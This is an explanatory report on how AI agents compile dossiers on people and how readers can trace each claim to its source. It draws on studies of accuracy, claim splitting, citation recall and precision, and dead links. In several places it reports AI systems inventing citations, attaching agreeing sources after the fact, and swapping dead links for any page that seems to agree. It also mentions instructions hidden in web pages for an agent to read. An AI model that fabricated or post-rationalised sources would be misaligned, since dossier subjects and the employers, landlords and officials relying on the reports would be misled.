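# Tracing Claims to Sources in AI-Compiled Reports on People

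## What an AI-compiled dossier is and what it means to trace a claim

A dossier is a report on a named person or group, compiled from several sources to inform a decision. Employers use dossiers to decide whom to hire, and landlords use them to choose tenants. Banks, investors, police forces and ministries use them too. Until recently, a clerk, analyst or private investigator had to write each one, which limited how many were written. AI systems can now do much of the searching and writing. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes dossiers from sources anyone can query online, and tested it on volunteers.

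The subject of a dossier is the person it is about, and a claim is any statement in it that can be true or false on its own. People who make decisions about the subject have rarely seen the evidence, so they rely on claims that someone else, or a machine, selected and worded. Tracing a claim means going back from the sentence in the dossier to the evidence for it. How far back a reader can trace a claim depends on the kind of dossier and how the system compiled it.

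### The kinds of dossier

A background check confirms who an applicant is, where she has worked or lived, and whether she has a criminal record or unpaid debts. An employer or landlord then decides whether to offer the job or the flat. US law calls a background check a consumer report when a third party supplies it. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which runs criminal-record checks, issued over 7.4 million certificates in 2023–24.

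A due diligence report covers fewer people in more depth. An investor or a company about to sign a deal orders one on a founder, director or seller, and uses it to decide whether to go ahead and on what terms. It describes the person's past businesses, holdings, lawsuits and reputation.

Banks also run a narrower search, called an adverse-media search, for bad news about a customer. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, defines such news broadly, as public information that a financial institution would consider relevant to managing financial-crime risk. According to Plenitude Consulting's *Wolfsberg Group Publishes FAQs on Adverse Media Screening* (2022), the results can inform a decision to take on, keep or drop a customer. UK industry guidance recommends these searches as an extra measure that firms may apply, but it does not prescribe how to search, according to Hogan Lovells'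 *Anti money laundering new guidance on adverse/negative news screening*. Two banks can therefore search for the same person in different ways and end up with different files.

Police and security analysts write intelligence summaries, often from open sources such as social media, company registers and news. Commanders and officials use these summaries to decide whether to investigate, watch or restrict somebody. One that West Midlands Police wrote in 2025 about a visiting football club's supporters included a match that never took place. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina, September 2026) reported that the facial-recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that goes from a face match to possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues,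 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that most of the work went into collecting and analysing material, with far less on verifying and reporting it.

A case file summary starts from documents that an authority already holds. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a language model to condense transcripts of asylum interviews for the official who grants or refuses the claim. The digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group dates the full rollout to April 2026. The DBS has a similar tool for another of its jobs, deciding whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026) found the tool in a government register and reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that about 16 caseworkers receive some 1,200 cases a month, and that each case arriving through the online portal comes with an AI summary of the evidence. The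 caseworker still decides whether the case goes further.

### How a system compiles one

All of these systems rest on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next. Training on an enormous body of text gives the model this ability, but it leaves only a set of numbers, with no index of which page contributed what. A model working alone can therefore write a true sentence about a person with no source to cite, or write a false one in the same tone.

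Web retrieval is the usual remedy. Software searches the web and copies text from the results into the model's input before the model writes. *mimeo* (2026), a paper on AI-written profiles of living experts, reports a small test of the benefit, using 20 questions about obscure positions the experts had taken. Two profiles written without sources got between one and four wrong, and the profile built on retrieved sources got none wrong. But with retrieval, the model can still draw on what it absorbed in training, and a finished sentence doesn't show whether it came from training or from the retrieved text.

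A research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads pages and writes a cited report with little human direction. The developer Simon Willison singles out the AI company Anthropic's definition of an agent as clear: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The model reasons about what information is still missing, calls a tool such as a search engine, takes in the result and reasons again. To produce a dossier, it has to identify the subject, search, read, extract and merge information, write the text and attach citations. The order of these steps varies between systems, and errors can enter at any step.

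An AI agent compiling a dossier on a person first has to establish which records are about that person. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, built an agent that compiles dossiers on medical researchers for the University of Illinois Chicago. It starts from a "seed", meaning the researcher's name, institution and any grant records already on file. It then does identity matching, which is deciding whether a record or web page refers to the subject or to someone else. An employer looking into Anna Weber, a fictional candidate for a finance post, would have her CV as a seed but would still need to distinguish her from many other people with the same name. Mistakes at this point do the most damage because they affect everything that follows. Arvan and colleagues write that a profile error "cascades" to every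 publication, grant and summary.

Such mistakes are not rare even for good systems. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had language models match pseudonymous online accounts belonging to the same person. At best the models found 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, so about one proposed match in ten was wrong. A candidate with a CV should be easier to match, though less so if the name is common.

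Then the agent searches. In Chicago it had up to 25 turns, and in each it set itself an objective and searched five research databases or the open web. It could not get into LinkedIn or Google Scholar, which block automated access, or into subscription news archives. What an agent finds also depends on how the query is worded. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that New York Times reporters used to search about three million pages of documents on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. For a question about a person, it looked for pages containing the name or a variant of it, so it would probably miss a page on which the scanning software had garbled the name.

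The system can lose information when it reads sources. Long pages are expensive to process, so in the Chicago system a smaller, cheaper model reads each web page first and passes on only what the agent asked for. If it omits a sentence about a successful appeal, the larger model that writes the dossier never receives that sentence. An attacker can also hide instructions to the model in a page. Another model has to describe photographs in words, and any mistakes in its descriptions become part of the evidence.

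The system reads its sources and extracts separate findings, such as a job with its dates, a fine or a quotation. This step tends to lose context. *mimeo* points out that distilling a person's record can turn a conditional remark into a rule, or present a position the person has since abandoned as current. The software in that paper checks quotations against the source text, but it still credited one to the wrong source.

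Merging joins findings about the same event and removes repeats. Merging too little can make one news-agency story look like five, while merging too much removes evidence. The Times team built a method for spotting duplicate pages and set it to catch as many as possible. By their estimate, it caught 86% of the real duplicates, but only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. The sample query in their paper leaves out flagged pages, so a report on a person could omit a page just because it resembled another. Some of the false matches were copies of the same page with different parts blacked out, a difference a reporter would want to see.

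When the model writes up its findings, it often states them more firmly than the evidence supports. One claim that fell short in Chicago presented a newspaper opinion piece as expert testimony. The model may also fill a gap with something from its training, and readers can't tell this from the sentence alone.

AI systems sometimes add citations after the report is written. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* says that in Anthropic's research product, several agents finish the research, and then a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find what each claim can cite. That order makes post-rationalisation possible, which means attaching a source that agrees with a claim the model produced some other way. AI systems can also invent citations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a database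 of over 2,000 court rulings worldwide that dealt with material an AI had made up.

Less dramatic errors seem to be more typical of dossiers. Two reviewers in Chicago checked 507 findings against their sources, and one or both of them rejected 93. The main problem in 45 of the 93 was the citation: 33 cited a weak source, such as a page from a directory of doctors, eight cited no source, and four had a broken or mismatched link. Another 16 credited the researcher with work to which they had contributed too little.

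### What traceability is

Traceability is the property that a reader can follow a claim back to the evidence for it and check each step. A link at the end of a sentence is only the beginning of that, because up to five things have to hold behind it:

- Support: the cited passage, read in context, states or entails the claim.
- Origin: the model drew on that source when it wrote the claim.
- Identity: the source is about the subject and not about a namesake.
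- Reliability: the source deserves belief, and two sources that count as two are not copies of one.
- Inference: where no source states the claim outright, the step from the evidence to the conclusion is sound.

A claim is traceable if a reader can test these links. The links may still turn out to be broken, so traceability differs from accuracy.

A claim can be true and still be hard to trace. Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and in the 2024 pilot of the Home Office tool, the summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that the designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Specialists had removed the 9% of summaries they found inaccurate or incomplete, so most of what reached caseworkers was presumably right. But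 even if a summary correctly gave the month an applicant left home, a caseworker who doubted it would have to search the transcript to check. The problem grows with the error rate. After the rollout, 22% of 203 sampled summaries failed a first check, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

A claim can be traceable to a source and still be false. In June 2026 Techdirt, a technology news site, ran a piece by Josh Richman about a website called News-USA Today. Within two months, the website's articles had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, none of whom exists. A dossier could claim that one of them, "Emma Rodriguez", works for the foundation and cite the article, and a reader who opened the link would find the words there. Such material can fool, or nearly fool,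 experienced people. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recounts thinking that he had missed something major in his own reporting, when he had run into a real company's fictional website and a search engine's unreliable answers.

In such a case, the trail gives the reader a chance to notice the problem. Times reporters had instructions to check everything the Epstein agent produced against the cited documents and to add their own reporting, and most leads did not hold up. But a trail cannot expose an omission, because an omitted fact has no citation to follow. The DBS tool attaches a citation to each point in its summaries, yet Illingworth observes that a summary could entirely miss a page of the referral while every citation still worked.

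Explaining a model's decision is also different from tracing a claim. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes the "black box" problem, that it is unclear why AI systems produce the results they do. Solving that problem would mean explaining how the model works. Anna Weber's prospective employer needs a source, such as the regulator's notice with her name on it, and can check it without understanding the model. A complete account of the model's calculations would not show that anybody had fined her. The two tasks overlap only on where the claim came from, because whether the model really used the cited page is a fact about the model.

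Labelling a text as AI-made also does not help anyone trace its claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from a minister's letter that asylum applicants in Britain are not specifically told that officials used AI on their claims. Telling them would be more open, but they still would not know which line of the transcript a sentence in the summary was based on. Public registers of algorithms have the same limitation. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, British departments publish a record for each tool, but readers cannot use it to trace a particular claim about a person.

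### Five claims about Anna Weber

Suppose that the employer receives an AI-compiled dossier on Anna Weber, and that it contains these claims:

1. She was finance director of Norvik Ltd from 2016 to 2019.
2. A regulator fined her in 2018.
3. Two outlets report that she left under investigation.
4. She shows signs of financial strain.
5. No litigation was found.

The finance-director claim raises questions of both support and origin. It has several parts (the post, the company and two dates). If a company register confirms that she became a director in 2016 but doesn't give the year she left, citing it supports only part of the claim. The model may also have taken the whole sentence from her CV and then cited a press release that happens to agree. The reader would then think the claim had been independently confirmed when it rested only on her own word.

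For the fine, the link to test is whether the regulator's notice is about the same Anna Weber. The notice may be authentic and the amount correct, but the person fined may be someone else with that name.

The claim about two outlets is a test of reliability, which includes whether the sources are independent of each other. If the second outlet rewrote the first one's article, the employer has only one report. The wording can also mislead, because it can be true that two outlets report an investigation even if there never was one.

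A claim that someone is under financial strain is probably an inference, not stated in any source. The model may have drawn it from a house sale, a late filing and a move to a cheaper district. Each of these has other explanations, so an employer can judge the conclusion only by seeing those facts and how the model reasoned from them.

Checking the litigation claim also means checking an inference, from a search that found no lawsuits to the conclusion that there were none. No document can support that conclusion by itself. The evidence is the search, so the employer would need to know which courts it covered, for which years and under which spellings of Anna Weber's name. The Chicago agent files a coverage report that marks each part of a dossier as found, confirmed absent, or searched and empty. "No litigation was found" could mean either of the last two, but only "confirmed absent" would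 mean that she has not been in court.

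## How accurate whole dossiers about people have been

Anna Weber's prospective employer may not have time to trace every claim, and may instead ask how often dossiers like hers are right. Three studies published in 2026 measured this, each with different judges. Paleka and colleagues asked volunteers to read the dossiers on themselves. Arvan and colleagues gave the Chicago agent's findings to two members of staff who run the office's reporting on researchers' impact. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, had people check every fact that an agent collected about 30 computer scientists. The share of claims that failed ranged from about 3% to about 21%, partly because the systems differed and partly because the judges counted different things.

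### How many claims were wrong

Paleka and colleagues used an AI agent to compile dossiers on about 140 people who had agreed to take part. The agent started from a name and enough extra information to rule out namesakes. It could use social media, public registers and commercial databases, but no closed government or company systems. The average dossier ran to about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. According to a Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), 89 volunteers read their dossiers in full and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and almost 97% found at least one error.

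The 97% and 8.2 results are compatible because a dossier this long can be mostly accurate and still contain a false statement. A closer analysis of the dossiers on 20 volunteers found that about 3% of the statements were false, and that nobody could confidently call another 2% or so right or wrong. If each statement independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier needs only about 115 statements to have a 97% chance of containing a false one, and 12,800 words have room for far more than that.

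Some of the errors were comic, such as listing a cat as a volunteer's sister after the agent found a Facebook account that a family had set up for it. Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of inflating their achievements, and the volunteer said an accusation like that could end a career. ifanr's *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that 13% of the assessed false statements could do serious harm.

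Chen and colleagues counted individual facts. They picked 30 people at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference, obtained their consent, and gave the agent only each person's full name and main affiliation. Human reviewers accepted a fact if it was true and explicitly tied to the right person. They removed duplicates and marked entries too vague to check as invalid.

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the agent produced about 96 facts per person, and 93% of them passed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o it produced about 70, of which 92% passed. With GPT-4.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, it produced about 101, but only 79% passed. The software around the model was the same each time, so switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-4.1 tripled the number of facts that failed, from about seven per person to about 21. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger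 models, which may well do better, but a buyer can't assume that a system's accuracy figure still holds after the vendor changes the model.

Most of the other systems in the same comparison did far worse. Chen and colleagues asked five models about the same people without web search, and four got no facts right, while the fifth got 7% right. Meta AI's research mode could search the web, but fewer than 1% of the 18 facts it gave per person passed. GPT-4o with web search and extra reasoning reached 92%, as good as the purpose-built agent, but gave only nine facts per person.

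The reviewers also checked whether each web address the agent collected opened and led to a page about the right person. With Gemini 2.5 Pro all of them did, and with GPT-4.1 all but about one in 200 did. Yet 7% of the facts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% of those from GPT-4.1 failed. The agent must have made most of the errors after finding a suitable page, when it read the page or combined it with others. An employer who clicks a link in such a dossier and sees a page about the right Anna Weber has learned little about whether the claim is true.

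The Chicago result is lower than these, but it measures how many findings were usable, not how many were true. Both reviewers accepted or edited 414 of the 507 findings (81.7%), and Arvan and colleagues call those findings usable. They include edited findings, which had something wrong that the reviewer could fix, and exclude rejected findings that could still be true. Most of the 93 rejections were over sourcing or the credit given to the researcher, but 22 were for findings that didn't amount to the kind of "impact" the office records. Many of these described things the researcher had really done, such as treating patients. Eight other findings were under the wrong heading, and two had nothing to do with the person's work.

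A rate of false claims can't be calculated from these numbers, because the reviewers used one label, "unsupported by source", for both inventions and exaggerations. The four broken or mismatched links came closest to outright fabrication, but even a broken link may once have led to a real page. The 81.7% in Chicago is the share of findings that two professionals would keep, while the volunteers' 8.2 out of 10 is an average of overall impressions, so the two figures are close only by coincidence.

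The two professionals also disagreed a good deal. They both rejected 31 findings, while for the other 62 one of them rejected what the other kept. Overall they agreed on 88% of findings, which sounds high. But one reviewer kept about 90% of everything and the other about 86%, so even if they had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

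(0.878 − 0.784) / (1 − 0.784) ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.43 is usually called "moderate". Most of the disagreement was about how much a researcher must achieve for it to count as an impact and who deserves credit for a grant. A dossier for an employer contains similar judgements, such as whether someone "led" a project or "left under investigation".

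Reviewers also worked quickly. Each spent a median of 14 minutes per researcher on a median of about 45 findings, or roughly 19 seconds per finding. Their instructions were to open the source before deciding. In 19 seconds, a person who knows the field can confirm that a grant record exists and has the right name on it, but can hardly read a long article to check whether it supports a sentence about it.

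### How the agents compared with people

People make mistakes in such work too, so Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about the family, relationships, homes and other biographical details of seven of the volunteers. They could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services. After about four hours they had 55% right, at an average cost of $284 per investigation, by Antipov's account. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70 it got 78% right, including 15 questions that none of the three investigators got right.

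Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or consult some records that exist only offline. Antipov gives the share of questions answered correctly, but not how the agent's other 22% divided between wrong answers and blanks, which an employer would want to know. Leaving out where somebody lived in 2015 is an inconvenience, but the subject may lose a job if the dossier gives a wrong address that leads to another person's court record.

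In Chen and colleagues' study, human experts took about 18 minutes per subject and found about 15 facts, all of them correct. The agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 21 minutes and returned roughly 89 correct facts, nearly six times as many, along with seven incorrect ones. The experts may have written down only what they were sure of. Somebody looking for leads would take the longer list, but a landlord who will turn down a tenant over a single line might be better served by the experts' 15 facts.

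In Chicago, the work per researcher reportedly fell from 15 hours to 14 minutes. The 15 hours is the staff's estimate, and Arvan and colleagues didn't time anyone doing the job by hand. They also didn't have the reviewers mark human-written dossiers in the same way, so nobody knows whether a person's first draft would have scored above or below 81.7%.

### What each judge can miss

The subject of a dossier can check it without a source because they already know the facts. The volunteer with the cat could see the mistake at once, but a stranger would have found a real account with a plausible connection to the family. Anna Weber would know immediately that no regulator had ever fined her.

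But subjects don't know everything a dossier might contain. They may be unaware of what a former colleague has written about them, or wrong about their own dates. They may also deny something true or let a flattering mistake pass. The volunteers had little reason to do either, since no job or flat was at stake, but a real applicant would have more. A single rating for 12,800 words probably mixes accuracy with other impressions. About 80% of the volunteers saw at least one fact they had thought extremely hard to find, and being impressed by that may have made them more generous about the rest. The 50 or so volunteers who didn't complete the questionnaire might have given different ratings.

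Staff can compare a claim with its source, and they know what the office needs. But they can't tell when the source is wrong, or when it is accurate but about somebody else with the same name and a similar career, so a reviewer could easily accept the claim about Anna Weber's fine. The Chicago reviewers also didn't check the researchers' publications individually. The agent pulled those straight from databases for whichever author it had matched, on the reasoning that checking the researcher's profile pages would reveal a wrong match. Arvan and colleagues didn't ask the researchers whether their dossiers were right, though they propose doing so.

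Researchers who check every fact by one definition are more consistent than volunteers and probably more patient than busy staff. But they look for confirmation in much the same places as the agent did, so a false date repeated on three websites is likely to pass. Chen and colleagues also chose academics because academics' rich, well-structured public records make facts easier to verify. Someone with a common name, a thin online record and no list of publications would be harder for the agent to research and for people to check, so 93% may be too high for an ordinary tenant.

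Paleka and colleagues tested whether the agent could notice false information about someone online by planting details about one volunteer that they could later remove. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the volunteer's birth year and home town on social media, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. According to ifanr, the finished dossier included a note that the subject seemed to be blurring the record on purpose. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was that the agent spent 5% more of its budget on checking.

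This result is encouraging, but it covers only one person and the lies were mild. The true birth year and home town were presumably still available elsewhere, so the agent could notice a conflict. There was no true version of the detail about the girlfriend to find, and that detail took extra work. An article written to make the subject look bad would be a harder test, because it could be detailed, consistent and the only source on the matter.

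None of these judges can easily see what a dossier leaves out. The Chicago reviewers were free to add missing findings but added none, which Arvan and colleagues attribute to a design that asks people to prune a long list. They ran a separate test on profile pages, such as a researcher's page on a university website. They pooled everything that the agent and a human searcher had found, then checked how much of the pool each had. When the person searched without AI, the person and the agent each found 82% of the pages. When the person used an AI chat assistant, the person found 85% and the agent 76%, mostly because the agent couldn't query Google Scholar. The real figures could be lower, because the pool excludes pages that nobody found. Profile pages are also among the easiest things to look for, and a search would be much more likely to miss a successful appeal against a fine or a correction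 that a newspaper printed a year later.

### Why the average says little about the claim that matters

Suppose a dossier on Anna Weber contains 300 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, which is better than any of the agents above did overall. The dossier would contain 6 errors on average. If errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong, the chance that all 300 claims are right is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. For an even chance of a dossier without errors, each claim would need about a 99.8% chance of being right.

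Errors are not always independent. If the agent picks the wrong Anna Weber, dozens of claims fail together. In an extreme case, 98 of 100 dossiers might be flawless while the other two describe the wrong person throughout. The average accuracy is still 98%, but now 98% of the dossiers have no errors. The same average can therefore mean a few mistakes in almost every dossier, or two dossiers that are entirely wrong and none with smaller errors. The volunteers' results look more like scattered mistakes, since nearly everyone found at least one. But the researchers had supplied details to distinguish each volunteer from other people with the same name, which removed a main cause of dossiers about the wrong person.

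An average also mixes easy claims with hard ones. In Chicago, 97% of the findings about people's careers were usable, compared with 80% for media coverage and 65% for effects on a community or on policy. Chen and colleagues found even wider differences across 17 kinds of sensitive information. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher overall than GPT-4.1, at 93%, but on one kind it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4.1. On another kind, Gemini scored 98% and GPT-4.1 scored 21%.

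The claims that decide a case are likely to be among those that are harder to get right. Job titles and degrees make up much of a dossier, and they tend to appear in several sources. An accusation or a sign of money trouble is rarer, and it may depend on one document or on the model's reasoning. If 290 of the 300 claims are routine and 99% accurate, and the ten that could lose Anna Weber the job are 70% accurate, the expected errors are 2.9 among the routine claims and 3 among the ten. Overall accuracy is still 98%, but about half the expected errors are in the ten claims the employer will act on.

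Rare events make this worse. Suppose a regulator has fined ten of 10,000 applicants. A system finds all ten, but also wrongly reports a fine for 0.5% of the other 9,990, which is about 50 people. It is right about fines for about 99.5% of applicants, yet about 50 of the 60 dossiers that mention a fine are wrong. An employer who reads that Anna Weber was fined has one of those 60 dossiers. The 99.5% comes almost entirely from people whose dossiers mention no fine, so the employer can't use it to judge whether she was fined.

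The two news reports allow a rough estimate of how often serious errors appear in the volunteers' dossiers. If 3% of statements are false and 13% of those could do serious harm, then about one statement in 250 is a seriously harmful error, and a dossier with 300 statements would contain one on average. This assumes that both percentages describe the same set of statements, which they may not. Even if the volunteer accused of inflating their achievements had rated the rest of the dossier fully accurate, an employer would have remembered the accusation. Antipov points out that such conclusions are especially dangerous when readers mistake a detailed, convincing dossier for a verified document, and the thousands of accurate words around the accusation would have made that mistake easier to make.

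## Whether the cited source supports the claim

An employer worried about one accusation in a dossier can open the cited source and check whether it supports the claim, rather than rely on average accuracy. This is harder than it sounds because one sentence often makes several claims, and the source may support only some of them.

### Splitting a sentence into claims

Suppose the dossier on Anna Weber contains this sentence: "Weber, then finance director of Norvik Ltd, allegedly approved payments to her brother's firm in 2018 and resigned the next year, after a regulator fined her." A person or a program could split it into five claims:

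1. Weber was finance director of Norvik Ltd in 2018.
2. Someone alleged that Weber approved payments to her brother's firm in 2018.
3. Weber resigned from Norvik in 2019.
4. A regulator fined Weber.
5. The fine came before she resigned.

Once a sentence is split into claims, each claim can have its own source and its own verdict. Without the split, the checker has to give one verdict on a sentence that may be only partly supported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies by an early version of ChatGPT and found that the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones.

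A careless split changes the meaning. Dropping "allegedly" produces "Weber approved payments to her brother's firm", which is far more serious than anything in the dossier. The checker may then reject a claim that the dossier never made, or accept it after finding the newspaper article about the allegation, which has the same names and payments. Dropping the date can turn "was finance director in 2018" into "is finance director", and a current staff page without her name will then seem to prove the dossier wrong. Splitting can also hide an implied causal link. The original sentence implies that she resigned because of the fine, and both halves can have good sources even if no source connects them.

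Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured how often splitting text into claims goes wrong. They tested four methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between 89% and 99% of the claims followed from the original text. To test for lost context, they had the model write a second version of each claim that restored all the available context, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The missing context changed the verdict for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the method and search engine.

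For another 7% to 10%, both the short and full versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. The paper's example is a sentence that calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. Splitting the sentence can reduce this to "Miller is an architect," and a search may then find a Miller who designs buildings. The same error could lead a dossier to cite a stranger's record as evidence about its subject.

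Splitting a sentence into claims can also leave out details, which then go unchecked. VeriScore, one of the two most faithful methods, covered only 56% of the checkable details. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson designed, was equally faithful and covered 88%. It puts any context it has inferred in square brackets, so a reader can see what the program added. If the surrounding text doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify returns "Cannot be disambiguated" and produces no claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a newer procedure that can also decline to split an unclear sentence. It has a separate step for relationships between parts of a sentence, which might preserve the link between Weber's fine and her resignation. Declining to guess is sensible, but somebody then has to check the skipped sentences by hand.

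*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) labels whole sentences instead of splitting them into parts, which keeps splitting errors out of its results. One bad part is enough to fail a sentence, but the label doesn't show the employer which part failed. For a dossier, it seems best to split the sentence to find the fault, then withhold the whole sentence until someone has fixed it.

### What counts as support

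Much of the work on support uses a test that Google researchers set out in 2021. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a sentence "attributable to identified sources" on two conditions. The system must supply the source passages along with the sentence, and a generic hearer, roughly an ordinary reader with no inside knowledge, must agree with this statement at some chosen level of confidence:

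According to P, s.

P stands for the passages and s for the sentence, which the reader interprets as of a particular time. The sentence also has to make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested because it doesn't identify him. "George Harrison was 25 years old" can't be tested either, because he was 25 for only a year. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his first solo album came out" can be tested. A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports it, since the test allows simple reasoning from the passages.

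The "according to" test is useful for checking accusations. If an article reports only that a former colleague accused Weber of approving the payments, then "According to the article, a former colleague accused Weber of approving the payments" passes, but "According to the article, Weber approved the payments" fails. The test doesn't cover whether the article is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures, so an invented news story can fully support the false claim it contains.

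Min and colleagues turned support into a score for biographies. They asked three systems for a biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split the text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

FActScore = supported facts / all facts,

and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71%. These systems are long out of date, so the scores are history.

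But some of the details still matter for dossiers. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and Perplexity's roughly halved even though it could search. Most subjects of dossiers are more obscure than anyone with a Wikipedia page. Many errors were close to the truth. For example, Perplexity named a baseball player as his league's pitcher of the year, when Wikipedia listed him as pitcher of the week. Perplexity's citations didn't show which sentences were right, since 36% of the supported sentences had one and so did 38% of the unsupported ones.

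FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong conviction. It also ignores omissions, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes it as essentially a measure of precision. A biography that blends two people with the same name could also score well if each fact is true of one of them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) deals with this by sorting the facts by person before checking them.

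### Citation recall and precision

FActScore compares everything with one reference work, but a dossier cites a different source for almost every claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for text of that kind:

Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / claims that need a source

Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

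Recall falls when claims lack support, and precision falls when citations don't help support them. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, needs a source. Under their rules, a citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision if the claim's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. If one page gives Weber's job and another gives her dates, the dossier shouldn't lose precision for combining them.

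A dossier might have 10 claims and 12 citations. Five claims each have one citation that fully supports them, and a sixth has two that support it only in combination. That makes six supported claims and seven useful citations. Three more claims have one useless citation each, and the tenth has none. The last two useless citations are attached to claims that other citations already support.

Recall = 6/10 = 60%

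Precision = 7/12 ≈ 58%

The two numbers are close, but repairs affect them differently. If the agent deletes the five useless citations, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%. The dossier looks tidier but still has four unsupported claims. If the agent instead deletes those four claims and their three citations, recall rises to 100% and precision to 7/9, or 78%. An unsupported accusation can lose Weber the job, while a useless extra link wastes a minute of the reader's time, so an employer should care more about recall and should not rely on a vendor's precision figure alone.

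Liu and colleagues had people use these measures to evaluate four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) in early 2023. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. They suggest that systems that copy closely from their sources cite accurately but include irrelevant material. A well-written, relevant paragraph about Weber is therefore not evidence that its sources support it.

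### Four ways a citation can fail

A precision score counts all useless citations the same way, but they have different causes and need different remedies. The link may never have existed, may have stopped working, may open the wrong document, or may open the intended document but the claim isn't in it.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, studied links that don't open. Their software requested each page and, if that failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a dead link stale if it had an archived copy, since it must once have worked. If there was no copy, they called the link hallucinated because it probably never existed.

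Ten models and research agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hallucinated between 3% and 13% of their links by this definition. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate and the research agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. With stale links included, 5% to 18% of links didn't open. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had once worked, which suggests that the agent had really found those pages. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy.

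A missing archive copy doesn't prove that a model invented the address, though. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visits, but they also count a real page as hallucinated if the archive never saved it. Dossiers rely on local court notices and small firms' staff pages, which an archive could easily miss. An employer who can't open a link should treat the claim as unsupported for now, but not conclude that the agent made it up.

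Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own answers. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, many of which were behind paywalls or blocked automated visits. The repair guarantees only that a page opens. A model replacing a dead link may pick any live page that seems to agree with the claim, which is a form of post-rationalisation.

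Links to the wrong document are harder to notice. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave biomedical research questions to three freely downloadable models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations they produced led to no real record. One answer said a Covid vaccine was about 91% effective, which was roughly right, and named the right trial, but its citation led to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

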